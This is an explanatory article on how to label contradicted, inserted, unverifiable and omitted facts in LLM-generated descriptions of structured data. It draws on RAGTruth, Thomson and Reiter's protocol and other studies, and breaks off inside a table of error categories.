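# Labelling inserted, contradicted, unverifiable and omitted facts in LLM descriptions of structured data

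## What makes a description faithful to its record?

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing ordinary prose from structured data. A weather service may turn a table of temperatures into a forecast, and a shop may turn a specification sheet into a product description. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, count tables, graphs, charts and databases among the inputs, and sports news, financial reports and health care among the uses. Older systems mostly filled in templates that people had written by hand. The prose was stiff, but a template with a gap for the battery capacity can hardly invent anything else about the phone. Large language models (LLMs) write much more fluently and carry no such guarantee. Their output can still omit, alter or add facts, as Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes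 If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*

A record is the structured input for one description. It is in effect a list of facts, each with an entity, a type and a value. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) defines basketball statistics in this form, but uses "record" to mean a single fact. A slot is a field together with its value.

The record below belongs to the Arven 5, an invented phone.

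| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Arven 5 |
| Display | 6.1 in |
| Battery | 4,000 mAh |
| Weight | 172 g |
| Colours | black, blue |
| Headphone jack | no |
| Wireless charging | null |

Suppose that a model receives this record and produces the following text (also invented):

> The Arven 5 has a 6.4-inch display and a 4,000 mAh battery. It has a titanium frame, does not support wireless charging, and is the phone its designers are proudest of.

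The last row of the record holds a null value, which means that the field is present but empty, so the answer is unknown. This differs from the "no" beside the headphone jack, which is an answer.

### Checking in two directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, call a generated text correct if it mentions all and only the input facts. This definition requires two checks. The checker looks in the record for support for each claim in the text ("only"), and looks in the text for each required fact from the record ("all"). A description that gave the battery capacity and nothing else would pass the "only" check but fail the "all" check. A description that copied every field and added a titanium frame that the record doesn't mention would pass the "all" check but fail the "only" check.

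Both checks depend on entailment. One text entails another if a person who read the first would typically conclude that the second is very likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof, and entailment in one direction does not guarantee it in the other. "The Arven 5 comes in black and blue" entails "The Arven 5 comes in two colours", but the reverse fails because the number doesn't identify the colours. A description that says only "two colours" therefore makes a supported claim but omits which colours they are.

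Natural language inference models are trained to detect this relation. They take a premise and a hypothesis and classify the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two). Dušek and Kasner used such a model to check data-to-text output. They first turned each fact into a plain sentence with a template, the crudest of which produces sentences like "The battery of Arven 5 is 4,000 mAh". To find omissions, they used the generated text as the premise and checked whether it entailed each fact. To find hallucinations (their word for content without support in the input), they joined all the facts into one premise and checked whether it entailed the whole text.

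In one example, the record states that a place named Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated sentence is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This sentence does not entail that Blue Spice is a pub, so that fact is missing. The facts in the record do not entail anything about children, so that part of the sentence is a hallucination.

The method treats anything short of entailment as a failure, so it does not distinguish text that contradicts the record from text that goes beyond it. The model's probabilities would not have been a reliable way to tell the two apart. The model gave contradiction a probability of 0.72 for the sentence about children, although neither fact rules children out.

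### The four labels

A finer scheme needs separate names for these failures. A *contradicted* fact is a claim that conflicts with a value in the record. An *inserted* fact is a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts. An *unverifiable* fact is a claim that no admitted evidence can settle. The scheme's designer decides which evidence to admit. An *omitted* fact is a fact in the record that the text had to state but did not.

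Applied to the phone, the labels for claims come out as follows.

| Claim in the text | Entry in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4-inch display | 6.1 in | contradicted |
| 4,000 mAh battery | 4,000 mAh | supported |
| titanium frame | none | inserted; unverifiable if only the record counts as evidence |
| no wireless charging | null | open |
| the phone its designers are proudest of | none | inserted; unverifiable on almost any evidence |

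The label for the wireless-charging claim remains undecided for now, because it is unclear whether a flat denial contradicts an empty field or only supplies the missing value.

This table depends on how the description is split into claims, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats as a design choice for whoever builds the evaluation. The remark about the designers could count as one claim or as two (they are proud of the phone, and they are prouder of it than of any other). Liu and colleagues also want the splitting to preserve hedges, since "probably has a titanium frame" is a weaker claim than "has a titanium frame".

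Identifying omissions also requires knowing which facts the text had to state. In the basketball data of *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, one game comes with 628 facts. The human-written report mentions only some of them, and the rest do not count as omissions. Choosing what to mention is a separate task called content selection, which Osuji and colleagues list as the first stage of the traditional pipeline. Dušek and Kasner therefore restrict their two-way check to tasks without content selection. For systems that do select content, they would either check only for hallucinations or give the checker the selected facts.

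If the instructions for the Arven 5 asked for every field that has a value, the text omits the weight, the two colours and the lack of a headphone jack. The text also gives the wrong display size. Most readers would count this as one mistake, but a check that goes through the facts one by one will also report the correct size, 6.1 inches, as missing. A labelling scheme needs a rule for whether to count this as one error or two.

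### The labels in symbols

Let R be the record, T the text, c a claim in T, E the admitted evidence, and R* the set of facts in R that T had to state. Write ⊨ for "entails", ⊭ for "does not entail" and ¬c for the denial of c. Then:

- c is supported if R ⊨ c
- c is contradicted if R ⊨ ¬c
- c is inserted if R ⊭ c and R ⊭ ¬c
- c is unverifiable if E ⊭ c and E ⊭ ¬c
- a fact f in R* is omitted if T ⊭ f

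If the record is consistent, every claim is exactly one of supported, contradicted or inserted. "Unverifiable" depends on E rather than R, so it is not a fourth member of that set. "Omitted" applies to facts in the record rather than to claims, and the test is whether the text entails the fact.

If the record is the only evidence allowed (E = R), the condition for "unverifiable" becomes identical to the condition for "inserted". The two labels then apply to the same claims, so a scheme that checks only against the record needs only one of them.

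A claim can be inserted without being unverifiable when E contains more than the record. Suppose E also includes the manufacturer's list of materials. If the list gives titanium, it confirms the claim about the frame, and if it gives aluminium, it refutes it. Either way, the claim is no longer unverifiable, but it is still inserted because the record has not changed. The remark about the designers' pride is still both. In general, if the record settles a claim, the record plus further evidence should settle it too, so every unverifiable claim is also inserted, but not every inserted claim is unverifiable. This assumes that the further evidence never conflicts with the record. Where it might, the evaluator needs a rule for which source takes precedence, which Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy.

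Liu and colleagues' own formalism closely resembles the one above. They label each claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated "reference world", which may be a document, a database or a simulator. If the record is the reference world, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and inserted. They define an output as containing a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The titanium frame is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under this definition unless the evaluator adds the rule that the record is complete and anything missing from it is false.

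In practice, annotators usually attach labels to spans, which are continuous stretches of text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotation as a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason. An annotation of the wrong display size would cover characters 19 to 26 ("6.4-inch"), with the category "contradicted" and the reason that the record gives 6.1 inches. In the paper's example of a weather forecast, "mostly clear" skies are contradictory because the data show rain on Monday and Wednesday, and the strong winds are not checkable because the data lack wind speeds. Omitted facts, such as the weight of the Arven 5, occupy no characters, so they need a different kind of measure.

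### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature calls all these errors "hallucination", a word with no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is roughly the definition Kim and colleagues favour.

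The most common subdivision is between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. Its data-to-text example is a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A report that gives the team's standing as "(18-4)" contains an intrinsic hallucination. The sentence "Houston has won two straight games and six of their last seven" is extrinsic because the table doesn't show the sequence of earlier results. In the terms used above, intrinsic means contradicted and extrinsic means inserted.

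That correspondence depends on the survey's wording. Earlier, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) classified hallucinations by where their material comes from. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it ignores the source. One of their examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the news article names him as a likely candidate. They class the phrase as intrinsic because its material comes from the article. Under the survey's definition it seems extrinsic, because the article neither confirms nor denies that Khan had ever been mayor.

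More recently, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changed the distinction again. It defines intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input, including content that the input does not support, and extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. The titanium frame, which is extrinsic under the survey's definition, is intrinsic under this one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the newer usage, while *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) keeps the survey's. Readers who see either term in a results table therefore have to check which definition the paper uses.

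All of these versions classify only what is present in the output, not what is omitted, so the description with nothing but the battery capacity would count as free of hallucination. Some newer schemes include omissions. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven types of error, among them contradiction with the input, "baseless information" and "information omission". The last of these applies only when the task requires a complete account of the input, a condition that R* represents in the definition above. Another type covers invented statements about real entities that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. If the Arven 5 were a real phone, the line about its designers would fit there.

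### Faithful is not the same as true

Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the source provided, and factuality as agreement with real-world facts. A claim can have either property without the other. Kochelka and colleagues gave models deliberately false data, including a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and told them to keep every value exactly as given. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, so its claim was true but contradicted the record.

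Inserted facts can be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which is not in the reference answer but may well be accurate. Whether such additions are faults depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues defend them in summaries if they are factual and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for them in data-to-text generation, where the input may be a table of patient information and the reader expects the text to match the table.

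## How is a contradicted value told apart from an inserted fact?

Neither "6.4" nor "titanium" appears in the record of the Arven 5, so an annotator who only searched the record for the description's words would give the wrong display size and the invented frame material the same label. To tell them apart, the annotator has to first identify which attribute each claim describes.

The annotator first looks for the field, or combination of fields, that the claim concerns. If there is none, the claim is inserted. If there is one, the annotator checks whether the recorded value supports or contradicts the claim. Sometimes a relevant field does neither. If the text calls the phone "matt black", the colour field supports "black" but doesn't specify the finish, so the finish is inserted.

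Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, give their annotators a worked example. The record describes a building, Alan B. Miller Hall, with the address 101 Ukrop Way and a height of 36.5 metres. The generated text gives the address as 440 Terry Avenue and the height as 365 metres. Wang and colleagues class both details as factual errors rather than inventions, because the record has an address and a height and the text contradicts both.

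*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking generated answers in which a "contradicted" claim must come with the passage that refutes it, and a "baseless" claim (the paper's word for inserted) must come with no passage. By this rule, the display size is contradicted because an annotator can cite "6.1 in", and the titanium frame is inserted because there is no passage to cite.

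Labelling a value as contradicted also requires an assumption about how many values the field can have. A phone has one weight, so a description that says "180 g" contradicts a recorded weight of 172 g. A phone can come in any number of colours, so "available in green" contradicts a recorded list of "black, blue" only if the list is complete.

### Rounded, converted and derived values

Good prose often changes the form of a number. A simple test for rounding is to round the recorded value to the precision used in the text and see whether the two agree. Let v be the recorded value, s the number in the text and u the place value of the last significant digit in s. Then s is supported if |v − s| ≤ u/2. If the recorded display size is 6.1 inches, "a 6-inch display" is supported because u is 1 and the difference of 0.1 is within the limit of 0.5. "6.4-inch" is not supported because u is 0.1 and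 the difference of 0.3 exceeds the limit of 0.05.

The same approach covers other claims about the phone, provided that the annotator does the arithmetic before choosing a label.

| Claim | Working | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 cm display | 6.1 × 2.54 = 15.49 | supported |
| weighs 170 g | 2 g off; acceptable only if the zero is a rounded digit | depends on the tolerance |
| over 23 mAh of battery per gram | 4,000 ÷ 172 = 23.3 | supported |
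| over 25 mAh of battery per gram | 4,000 ÷ 172 = 23.3 | contradicted |
| 15.4 Wh battery | needs the voltage, which the record lacks | inserted |
| lighter than the previous model | needs another phone's weight | inserted |

No single field contains the battery capacity per gram, but two fields together are enough to check it. The watt-hour figure can't be checked, even though the record has a battery field, because 15.4 Wh would be correct at 3.85 volts and nothing in the record establishes the voltage.

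Missing units cause a similar problem. One of Wang and colleagues' records gives a locomotive's length as 17068.8, with no unit. A text that gives the length as 17068.8 metres must be wrong, because no locomotive is 17 kilometres long. Wang and colleagues still count the added unit as a hallucination rather than a factual error, because the record has no unit for it to contradict.

Errors in sums are easy to make and easy for annotators to miss. In a news example from Yu and colleagues, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The generated summary has "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers appear in the source, but the summary uses the total as the number of passengers. The summary's original annotators did not mark the error.

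### Partial lists

"Available in black" is literally true of the Arven 5, so under strict entailment the claim is supported. If the instructions asked for every colour, blue is an omitted fact. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that black is the only choice, which the record contradicts. The earlier definition of entailment doesn't settle which reading to use, because it depends on what a person would typically conclude. The simplest rule is probably to label what the text states and record the missing colour as an omission. "Available only in black" would then be a contradiction, because the text itself rules out other colours.

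To label an extra colour, the scheme needs a rule for whether lists in the record are complete. A shop's list of colours for sale probably is, but a knowledge graph's list of ingredients often isn't. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the record lists raisins as an ingredient of bionico, a Mexican dessert, and separately names the Mexican peso as Mexico's currency. A text claims that bionico contains raisins and Mexican peso, which they count as a factual error because the peso is in the record as a currency. Under the definitions used here, the record would contradict the claim only if its list of ingredients were complete. Their decision is closer to the older idea of an intrinsic hallucination as misused source material.

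### The RAGTruth corpus

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked human annotators to make decisions like these. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the request. The corpus has 17,790 responses from six models on three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and data-to-text writing.

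For the data-to-text task, the researchers sampled 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from a public dataset from the review site Yelp. They gave the models a record of each business in JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. Each record had fields for parking, reservations, outdoor seating, wifi, takeout, suitability for groups, music and ambience, along with up to three customer reviews. The researchers told the models to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words based only on the data, and not to make up information. Since the records contain both fields and prose reviews, either a field or a customer's remark can support a claim in the overview.

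Annotators marked each faulty span with one of four labels. An *evident conflict* directly opposes the source and is easy to verify, as with a wrong number or a misspelled name. A *subtle conflict* departs from the source in a way that alters the intended meaning. *Evident baseless information* is fabricated detail with no support in the source. *Subtle baseless information* goes beyond the source with inferred details, assumptions or sentiments. Niu and colleagues illustrate each with a business:

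| Label | Source | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| evident conflict | reservations: false | takes reservations |
| subtle conflict | a review: always crowded, so a table is hard to find | located in a crowded area |
| evident baseless information | takeout: true | takeout and delivery |
| subtle baseless information | a review: "Amazing happy hour" | happy hour daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

"Conflict" and "baseless information" correspond roughly to contradicted and inserted facts, but the match is weakest for subtle conflicts. A restaurant can be crowded and also stand in a crowded area, so the claim doesn't contradict the review, and a strict reader would call it inserted. The line between evident and subtle is also hard to draw. The precise happy hour times seem just as fabricated as the delivery service, and no harder to spot.

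A professional vendor supplied the annotators, who had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Each saw the source and the six models' responses on one page. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, but neither percentage separately measures how reliably they distinguished conflict from baseless information.

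The six models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date. Of the 6,198 data-to-text responses, 4,254 (68.6%) contained at least one hallucination, compared with about 30% for each of the other two tasks. Niu and colleagues partly blame inconsistent handling of the JSON data, especially times and attributes. Each model answered each prompt only once, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that most other answers to the same prompt might have been free of error. This weakens conclusions about any one business more than it weakens the average over a thousand.

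Baseless information was much more common than conflict across the RAGTruth corpus, but the ratio varies a great deal by task. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the characters in each type of span for the two tasks other than data-to-text writing. The ratio of baseless information to conflict is about twelve to one in question answering (28,986 characters to 2,349) but only about two to one in summaries (11,840 to 6,151). The corpus-wide pattern is therefore a poor guide to data-to-text writing, where a description can contradict the value in any filled field.

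### Null values read as "no"

Some Yelp fields hold null values, and the models often treated null as "no". For example, they described a business as having no outdoor seating when that field was null. Niu and colleagues label these spans as evident baseless information and also mark them *due_to_null*, so users of the corpus can treat them separately.

The same reasoning applies to the Arven 5, whose label was left open. The record has a field for wireless charging, but its null value supports neither "yes" nor "no", so "Does not support wireless charging" is an inserted fact. Reading null as "unknown" does not make the statement a contradiction, because "unknown" describes the record and not the phone, and the phone could lack wireless charging even though the field is null.

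Whether to count the denial as an error at all is more debatable. Niu and colleagues count it because the data normally use "False" or "No" for negation, so null must mean something else. Another, practical reason is that a customer who reads that a restaurant has no outdoor seating may go elsewhere, even though the restaurant may have plenty.

However, the instructions for writing the overviews never explained null, so the models had to infer its meaning. Niu and colleagues explained it only later, in the prompt that asked models to find the errors, which states that null is an unknown value and not a negation. Reading null as "no" would be correct in some databases, because people fill in only the features that a product or business has. A fair compromise is to count these errors but report them separately, since a sentence in the instructions might prevent many of them.

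The decision affects how the models compare. The table gives the data-to-text results, along with Niu and colleagues' other extra mark, which they use for unsupported claims that may be true.

| Model | Responses with a hallucination (of 1,033) | Marked spans | Due to null | May be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 272 | 384 | 69 (18%) | 52 (14%) |
| GPT-4 | 290 | 354 | 209 (59%) | 24 (7%) |
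| Llama 2 7B | 888 | 1,775 | 230 (13%) | 195 (11%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 983 | 2,803 | 439 (16%) | 260 (9%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 863 | 1,834 | 272 (15%) | 274 (15%) |
| Mistral 7B | 958 | 2,140 | 423 (20%) | 102 (5%) |

GPT-4 produced slightly more faulty responses than GPT-3.5, but more than half of its spans came from null values. If the labelling rule excluded null-value spans, the ranking would reverse. GPT-4 would have 145 spans left, and so at most 145 faulty responses. GPT-3.5 would lose at most 69 faulty responses, one for each of its null-value spans, and keep at least 203.

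### Unsupported claims that may be true

The second mark, *implicit_true*, covers claims that the source doesn't mention but that may be correct. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the generated text includes the claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. Nothing in the data supports this, though most restaurants do accept them. The mark applies to 907 of the 9,290 data-to-text spans (about 10%), compared with 29% of the question-answering spans.

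Niu and colleagues count these claims as hallucinations. They argue that models often get detailed facts wrong when relying on memory, partly because the memory is out of date, and that RAG applications usually tell models not to add such facts. The data-to-text instructions also told models not to add them, so mentioning credit cards breaks that instruction even if the claim is true.

One objection to counting added facts as errors is that some of them are correct, so the error rate overstates how often the reader is misinformed. Marking these facts as "may be true" only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't confirm that they are true. Confirming them would take evidence from outside the record.

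Later users of the corpus don't always keep the distinction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* treats a RAGTruth response as wrong if it has any marked span, even one that is factually correct. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a label for harmless additions. Its annotators sort sentences into "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" and "Supplementary", and "Supplementary" sentences count as faithful. The annotators therefore have to decide which additions are harmless.

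Even a very lenient reading that excludes every span with either extra mark would remove at most 2,549 of the 9,290 data-to-text errors, or 27%.

### Did the annotators miss errors?

More recent work suggests that the original labels are incomplete. Yu and colleagues re-annotated 2,675 responses from the RAGTruth test set, across all three tasks. A language model's judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 responses, and two authors then independently reviewed each of these. They found 1.68 times as many responses with hallucinations as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. Of the 3,540 new spans, 39% were unsupported generalisations and 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies like the miscounted passengers.

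More than half of the increase in faulty responses must come from question answering and summaries, not data-to-text writing. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) tabulates the original test labels, under which 579 of the 900 data-to-text responses contained a hallucination. Only the other 321 could change from clean to faulty, and Yu and colleagues report 676 such changes in total. Any large undercount in data-to-text writing must therefore be in the number of spans, not the number of faulty responses.

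The re-annotation still omits any error missing from the original labels that the model also failed to flag. Yu and colleagues kept the original labels wherever the model agreed with them, after finding more than 98% accuracy in a sample of 70. Over-flagging by the model is a smaller concern, because people reviewed everything it flagged.

Without such review, over-flagging is a real risk. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models and uses another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the annotator. In a sample check, the annotator's most common mistake was marking sound text as hallucinated, mainly in question answering and data-to-text writing. It was especially reliable on fabricated facts and contradictions of the structured record.

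Without human review, a dispute between model and annotator can be impossible to settle. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines 176 responses that RAGTruth labels as free of hallucinations. Three model judges flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of them as hallucinatory. The paper concludes that its data cannot show whether repairs to these responses removed real errors or damaged good text. Yu and colleagues' review is better evidence, and it suggests that RAGTruth probably misses some hallucinations, though how many depends on how strictly the reviewers read.

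### Counting errors per fact

Wang and colleagues use counts in place of RAGTruth's four labels. Their records consist of triples, each with a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object, such as "Karlsruhe, country, Germany". Annotators count three things for each text:

- *factual errors*, which contradict a triple;
- *hallucination errors*, which add something that the triples neither contain nor reasonably imply;
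- *information misses*, which are predicates that the text does not attempt to express.

The word "attempt" prevents some double counting. If a text places Karlsruhe in Israel, it has one factual error and no information miss for that triple, because naming the wrong country still counts as an attempt to state the country. By the same rule, the 6.4-inch display of the Arven 5 is one error, and the correct size is not also counted as missing.

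The label depends on the record as well as the sentence. One record gives the place where the photographer Liselotte Grschebina died but not where she was born, so "born in Israel" is a hallucination error. If the record had included her birthplace, Karlsruhe in Germany, the same words would have been a factual error.

"Reasonably imply" is usually the vaguest part of such a definition. Wang and colleagues count an inference as reasonable if the information is absent from the triples but present in a reference text, a human-written description of the same record. For the locomotive with no unit, "millimetres" counts as reasonable because the reference texts use it, but "metres" does not.

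This rule prevents many disagreements between annotators, but it makes the label depend on what someone else wrote. If the reference text for the Arven 5 mentioned a titanium frame, annotators would accept the frame even though the record doesn't mention it. The rule is also useless for a new product that nobody has described yet. For unit conversions and sums, doing the arithmetic is a better test, because it needs only the record and general rules such as 2.54 centimetres to the inch.

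Two experts applied the scheme to 204 texts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.74 for factual errors and 0.69 for hallucination errors. The texts came from versions of T5, an older, small language model. One version was trained on 100 paired examples and another on the full set. A third was trained on the same 100 examples and then went through cycle training, in which one model turns data into text, a second turns text back into data, and each learns to reconstruct the other's input.

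Wang and colleagues divide the error counts by the number of triples, since longer records offer more chances for errors. Per hundred triples, the version with 100 examples made 8.05 factual errors (contradicted values) and 14.84 hallucination errors (inserted facts). Full training reduced these to 2.08 and 11.48, and cycle training to 0.49 and 2.57. All three versions inserted facts more often than they contradicted values, and full training removed most of the contradictions but less than a quarter of the insertions. If the 204 texts were split evenly, each version would have only 17 on each of the four datasets, so the combined figures deserve more weight than the results for any single dataset.

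## When is a claim unverifiable, and against what is it checked?

Niu's and Wang's annotators checked texts against the record, so they would label the Arven 5's titanium frame as inserted even if the phone did have one. An annotator who checked the description against the phone itself would then find no error in that claim.

Whether an unsupported claim counts as an error depends on the reference standard, which is the evidence annotators use to check claims. A true statement that the record doesn't support is an error under a record-only standard but not under a real-world standard, regardless of how the model came to make it.

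In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) explain the choice of what to check claims against with two examples from computer-written basketball reports. In one, a system writes that the Phoenix Suns will play their next game away against the Boston Celtics, although its input data contain nothing about the next game. In the other, the data show that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but don't give the location, and the system writes that the game was in Memphis. A home game is nearly always in the team's own city, but the league occasionally plays games abroad.

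| Claim | What happened | Record-only | Real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suns play next in Boston | they played Sacramento at home | error | error |
| Suns play next in Boston | they played in Boston | error | correct |
| Grizzlies' home game was in Memphis | it was in Memphis | error | correct |
| Grizzlies' home game was in Memphis | it was abroad | error | error |

Thomson and Reiter assume that the Memphis claim is always an error under a record-only standard. That seems too strict, because the definition of entailment used earlier requires only that a person would typically draw the conclusion, and most people who know the team would.

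*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) makes the strictness of the check an explicit setting. A source P supports a sentence s if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. "According to the record, the Arven 5 has a titanium frame" fails at any reasonable level, but "According to the game data, the Grizzlies played in Memphis" may pass or fail, depending on the level the evaluator chooses.

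Even this test allows some outside knowledge. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The test does not cover whether the source itself is true, which Rashkin and colleagues assign to a separate evaluation.

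### What readers want and what annotators can check

Thomson and Reiter chose the real-world standard, mainly because they think it is closer to what users want. A basketball fan wants to know where the game took place, whether or not the input had a field for it. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) add that likely but uncertain inferences are much of what a written summary offers over a table, and a record-only standard would discourage them. In a medical report, such inferences might need a hedge such as "probably", but sports writers rarely use one.

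This argument is weaker for the Arven 5. The shop can vouch for its specification sheet, but not for a frame material that the model supplied. A customer who paid extra for titanium would have a fair complaint if the frame turned out to be aluminium.

The real-world standard is also easier for annotators who know the subject. They can use websites they already trust, and they don't have to check whether a fact they know was also in the input. If the systems being compared had different inputs, annotators checking only against the input would need a different set of data for each system. Thomson and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because a system that draws on databases, free-text reports and the internet may have no clearly defined input.

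For short records, however, checking against the record is faster than checking against the world. Checking a description against the seven fields of the Arven 5 takes a minute, while finding out what the frame is made of could take much longer. Labels based on the world can also go out of date, as when "available in green" becomes true because the manufacturer adds that colour. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend replacing "the world" with a bounded, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

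### Lucky guesses

The main objection to checking claims against the real world is that this ignores whether the model had any grounds for them. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a competition to find errors in reports from three systems that had no data on upcoming games. The reports still named the next opponent and the day of the week, usually incorrectly. Thomson and Reiter don't expect a system to get facts right when its data lack them, but they do expect it to avoid the subject.

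The systems probably learned to do this from human-written reports, which often mention the next game. A system trained on them learns to include such a sentence without having the information to complete it. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) identifies content that human writers included but the data do not contain as a major cause of hallucination in basketball reports.

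Suppose an unsupported claim has probability p of being true. Under a strict record-only standard, it always adds one error, while under the real-world standard it adds 1 − p errors on average. If the claim names an opponent picked at random from the 29 other teams in the league, p is about 0.03, so the two standards nearly always agree. They nearly always disagree about a claim that a home game was played in Memphis, because p is close to 1. The choice of standard therefore matters most for models that guess well, and it probably matters more as models improve.

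*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of tests that score models on accuracy, arguing that they reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise objects to scoreboards that reward "lucky guesses". A model can earn a point on such a test by guessing, but not by answering "I don't know". An error count is less vulnerable to this problem, because a report with a lucky guess about the next game scores the same as a report that leaves the game out.

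Readers usually can't tell which claims are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models factual questions with the key detail removed, such as which tribe "this chief" led, without naming Geronimo. The models attempted 471 answers, and 52% were wrong. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 answers. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22% of their wrong answers to the complete versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study tested questions rather than records, but a model describing a record is likely to state an invented frame material as confidently as a recorded battery capacity.

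An evaluator can also use both standards by labelling every claim against the record alone and then noting separately whether it is true, if that is known. RAGTruth does part of this by marking unsupported claims that may be true.

### Why nobody can settle some claims

Thomson and Reiter's "not checkable" category combines claims that are impossible to check with claims that would take too long to check. They merged the two because both were rare. For product descriptions, it helps to separate them and to add two more reasons why a claim may be neither confirmed nor contradicted.

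Some claims are unverifiable because no evidence about them could exist. Thomson and Reiter's example is a claim about what players were worried about. The same applies to the remark that the Arven 5's designers are prouder of it than of any other phone, since only they know how they feel. If the text said that they had *called* it their proudest work, an annotator could look for an interview in which they said so.

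*Evidence exists but takes too much work to find.* A laboratory could identify the metal in the frame, but an annotator with ten minutes for the whole text could not. Checking that a basketball player "is averaging 19 points on the season so far" requires the data from every earlier game, and annotators in the 2021 competition could look at no more than four previous games. These labels depend on the time limit, and with more time annotators could mark some unverifiable claims as true or false. A clever annotator may be able to infer the answer without the extra time. Thomson and colleagues point out that a team that has lost its last five games can't have won four of its last eight.

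A claim can be unverifiable because the labelling scheme excludes the evidence needed to check it. If only the record counts as evidence, the claims about the titanium frame and the lack of wireless charging are both unverifiable, even if the manufacturer's website would confirm or refute them.

*The claim is opinion or praise.* If the text called the Arven 5 "a beautiful phone", there would be no fact to check. The line about the designers is also praise, but it makes a factual claim about what they feel.

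Words of praise or blame can sometimes be checked. Thomson and Reiter give an example text in which the Grizzlies had "a strong first half", and they mark "strong" as a wrong word because the team was losing 46–52 at half-time. Some cases in human-written reports are harder to judge. One writer called the Indiana Pacers "desperate", and annotators objected that the team had won half its games and still had about a quarter of the season to play. This looks more like a difference of opinion than an error.

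Whether unverifiable claims should count as errors is a separate decision. Liu and colleagues' definition leaves them out, but Thomson and Reiter count them. Thomson and Reiter accept that such claims could be true, but say they usually seemed to be false because they tended to need data from earlier games, which the systems didn't have.

That reasoning fails for writers who know more than the record contains. Thomson and colleagues had annotators check 40 human-written basketball reports in the same way. The annotators marked an average of 3.25 claims per report as not checkable, compared with about one per report for the three computer systems. Thomson and colleagues attributed the difference to the writers' first-hand information and knowledge of past seasons. The annotators found an average of 1.58 errors of other kinds per report, so counting uncheckable claims as errors would triple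 the human total, even though many of those claims may well be true.

### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to mark each error in a text, put it in one of six categories and supply a correction, whereas earlier human evaluations of accuracy mostly asked people to rate a whole text or compare two. They tested their protocol on 21 basketball stories averaging 289 words, seven from each of three neural systems. The examples below come mostly from their illustrative text, and the counts come from the 21 stories.

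| Category | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | two defeats, when the team had none | 184 |
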